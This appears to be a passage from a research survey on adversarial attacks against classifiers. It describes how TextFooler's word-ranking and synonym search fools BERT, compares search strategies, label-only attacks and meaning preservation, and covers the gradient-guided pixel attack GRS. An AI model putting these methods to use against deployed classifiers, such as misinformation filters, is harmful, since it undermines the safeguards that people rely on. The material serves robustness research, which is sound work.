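*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that uses only the model's scores. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the correct category's score falls. Starting with the word that matters most, it collects up to 50 synonyms and removes any that have a different part of speech or that, by an automatic measure, change the sentence's meaning too much. It then queries the model on the rest. If any of these synonyms change the label, TextFooler chooses the one among them that is closest in meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

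If deleting "good" in the example lowers the lead by 0.8, more than deleting any other word does, TextFooler tries the synonyms of "good" first and finds "decent". Ranking the seven words takes seven queries, more than testing all four replacements directly. But on a long review with dozens of synonyms per word, ranking saves many queries.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews, using an average of 827 queries and changing an average of 14% of the words. On shorter film-review sentences, it reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with 166 queries. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the film reviews was still 68.3%.

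### Comparing searches on the same synonyms

New text attacks often come with a new set of allowed replacements, which makes it hard to tell whether the search itself is better. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, therefore compared several searches using the same sets of replacements. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the HowNet dictionary. The share of words changed is calculated only from texts on which every search succeeded.

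| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Words ranked by gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| Best replacement anywhere in the text | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% |

Gaining the last few points of success takes many more queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of texts, used about 170 times as many queries as deletion ranking to gain less than 5 points. Testing every replacement in the text took ten times as many queries as deletion ranking but halved the number of words changed, which matters if the text has to keep its meaning.

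The gradient did worse than deletion here partly because it was used only to rank the words. A large gradient shows that the model is sensitive to a word, but the available synonyms may not change the input in a direction that helps the attack. With two other synonym sources, the gradient came within one percentage point of deletion's success rate and used less than half the queries. The choice of synonyms mattered much more than the ranking method. Deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7%, 54.3% or 91.9% of texts, depending on the synonym source and its similarity rules.

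Random order also did much better in these tests than in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Yoo and colleagues' attacks could change every word if needed, so a bad order mostly wasted queries and changed more of the text. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a bad order made the attack fail because it could change only a fixed share of the words.

Recent work has mainly focused on reducing the number of queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that first deletes whole sentences to find the most important one, then deletes words within it. On long film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the average number of queries from 425 to 362. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 9%. On Llama 3, it needed slightly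 more queries than deleting each word in turn, 454 compared with 430.

When queries are very scarce, even a label-only attack can do better than TextFooler. *LBA* (2026) compared attacks on short film reviews under three query limits. At the lowest limit, TextFooler succeeded on 26% of texts, while the label-only attacks succeeded on 95%. Label-only attacks usually replace many words at once until the label changes and then restore as many as they can, so they succeed early but leave a heavily altered text. Four earlier label-only attacks changed 19% to 25% of the words, while LBA changed 13%. Label-only attacks can also fail on most long texts. In *PivotAttack* (2026), the best of six succeeded on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews within 100 queries, although these attacks changed few words (at most 3.4% on average).

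### Whether the text keeps its meaning

If the new words change what a text says, the classifier may be right to change its answer. Automatic similarity scores are reassuringly high. Belde and colleagues report about 0.9 out of 1 for most attacks on long film reviews. Human judges are less consistent. For TextFooler, they rated 100 altered film reviews at 0.91 for similarity of meaning and gave 92% of them the same label as the original.

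Other attacks were far worse at preserving meaning. *TaeBench* (2024) describes a 2020 study of two synonym attacks, in which the new texts often lost their meaning and 38% introduced grammatical errors. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges decided that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack could delete words or replace them with a language model's suggestions, which fit the sentence but can be antonyms. The judges saw only fact-checking texts, where one changed word can make a true claim false, and nearly all the attacks were on an adversarially trained classifier. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), which describes another entry in the same contest on fooling misinformation classifiers, reports that 11% of altered texts kept their meaning.

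High success rates in text attacks can include many changes that are not adversarial examples. A search that tries more replacements is more likely to find one that the similarity rules wrongly allow.

### Shortlisting with the gradient and testing with queries

An attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient to choose a few candidates and then run the model to see which one works. In the example sentence, the gradient's top two replacements are "solid" and "decent". Testing both takes two queries and finds the one that changes the label. *Breaking BERT* (2025) attacks a tweet classifier similarly, ranking the words and then testing synonyms for each in turn.

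*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents GRS, an attack that swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but is more likely to add pixels that look useful based on the gradient and to remove those that seem to contribute least. It sets each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of that channel's gradient. GRS keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. After a rejected swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again until it accepts a swap.

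The shortlist of new pixels has to follow the gradient's ranking only loosely. On two robust ImageNet networks, GRS left 7.4% and 7.8% robust accuracy by doing this, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% when the ranking was followed closely. A strict ranking keeps proposing the few pixels with the steepest slopes, and their ranking is often wrong. The gradient was much better at judging which pixels to remove. On these networks, its rank correlation with the true effect was about 0.64 for pixels to remove, compared with about 0.1 for pixels to add.

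On 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was at least as strong as both sPGD and Sparse-RS. For example, it reduced accuracy to 26.4% on the XCiT transformer with 50 pixels, and to 5.0% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with $\ell_\infty$ training. The exception was the ResNet-18 with $\ell_2$ training, where GRS reduced accuracy to 6.4% and sPGD to 5.8%. Testing each swap contributed far more to the strength of GRS than choosing the pixels well. On five CIFAR-10 tests, accepting every swap without testing it raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points, while choosing the pixels at random in an earlier version of GRS raised it by at most 1.3 points.
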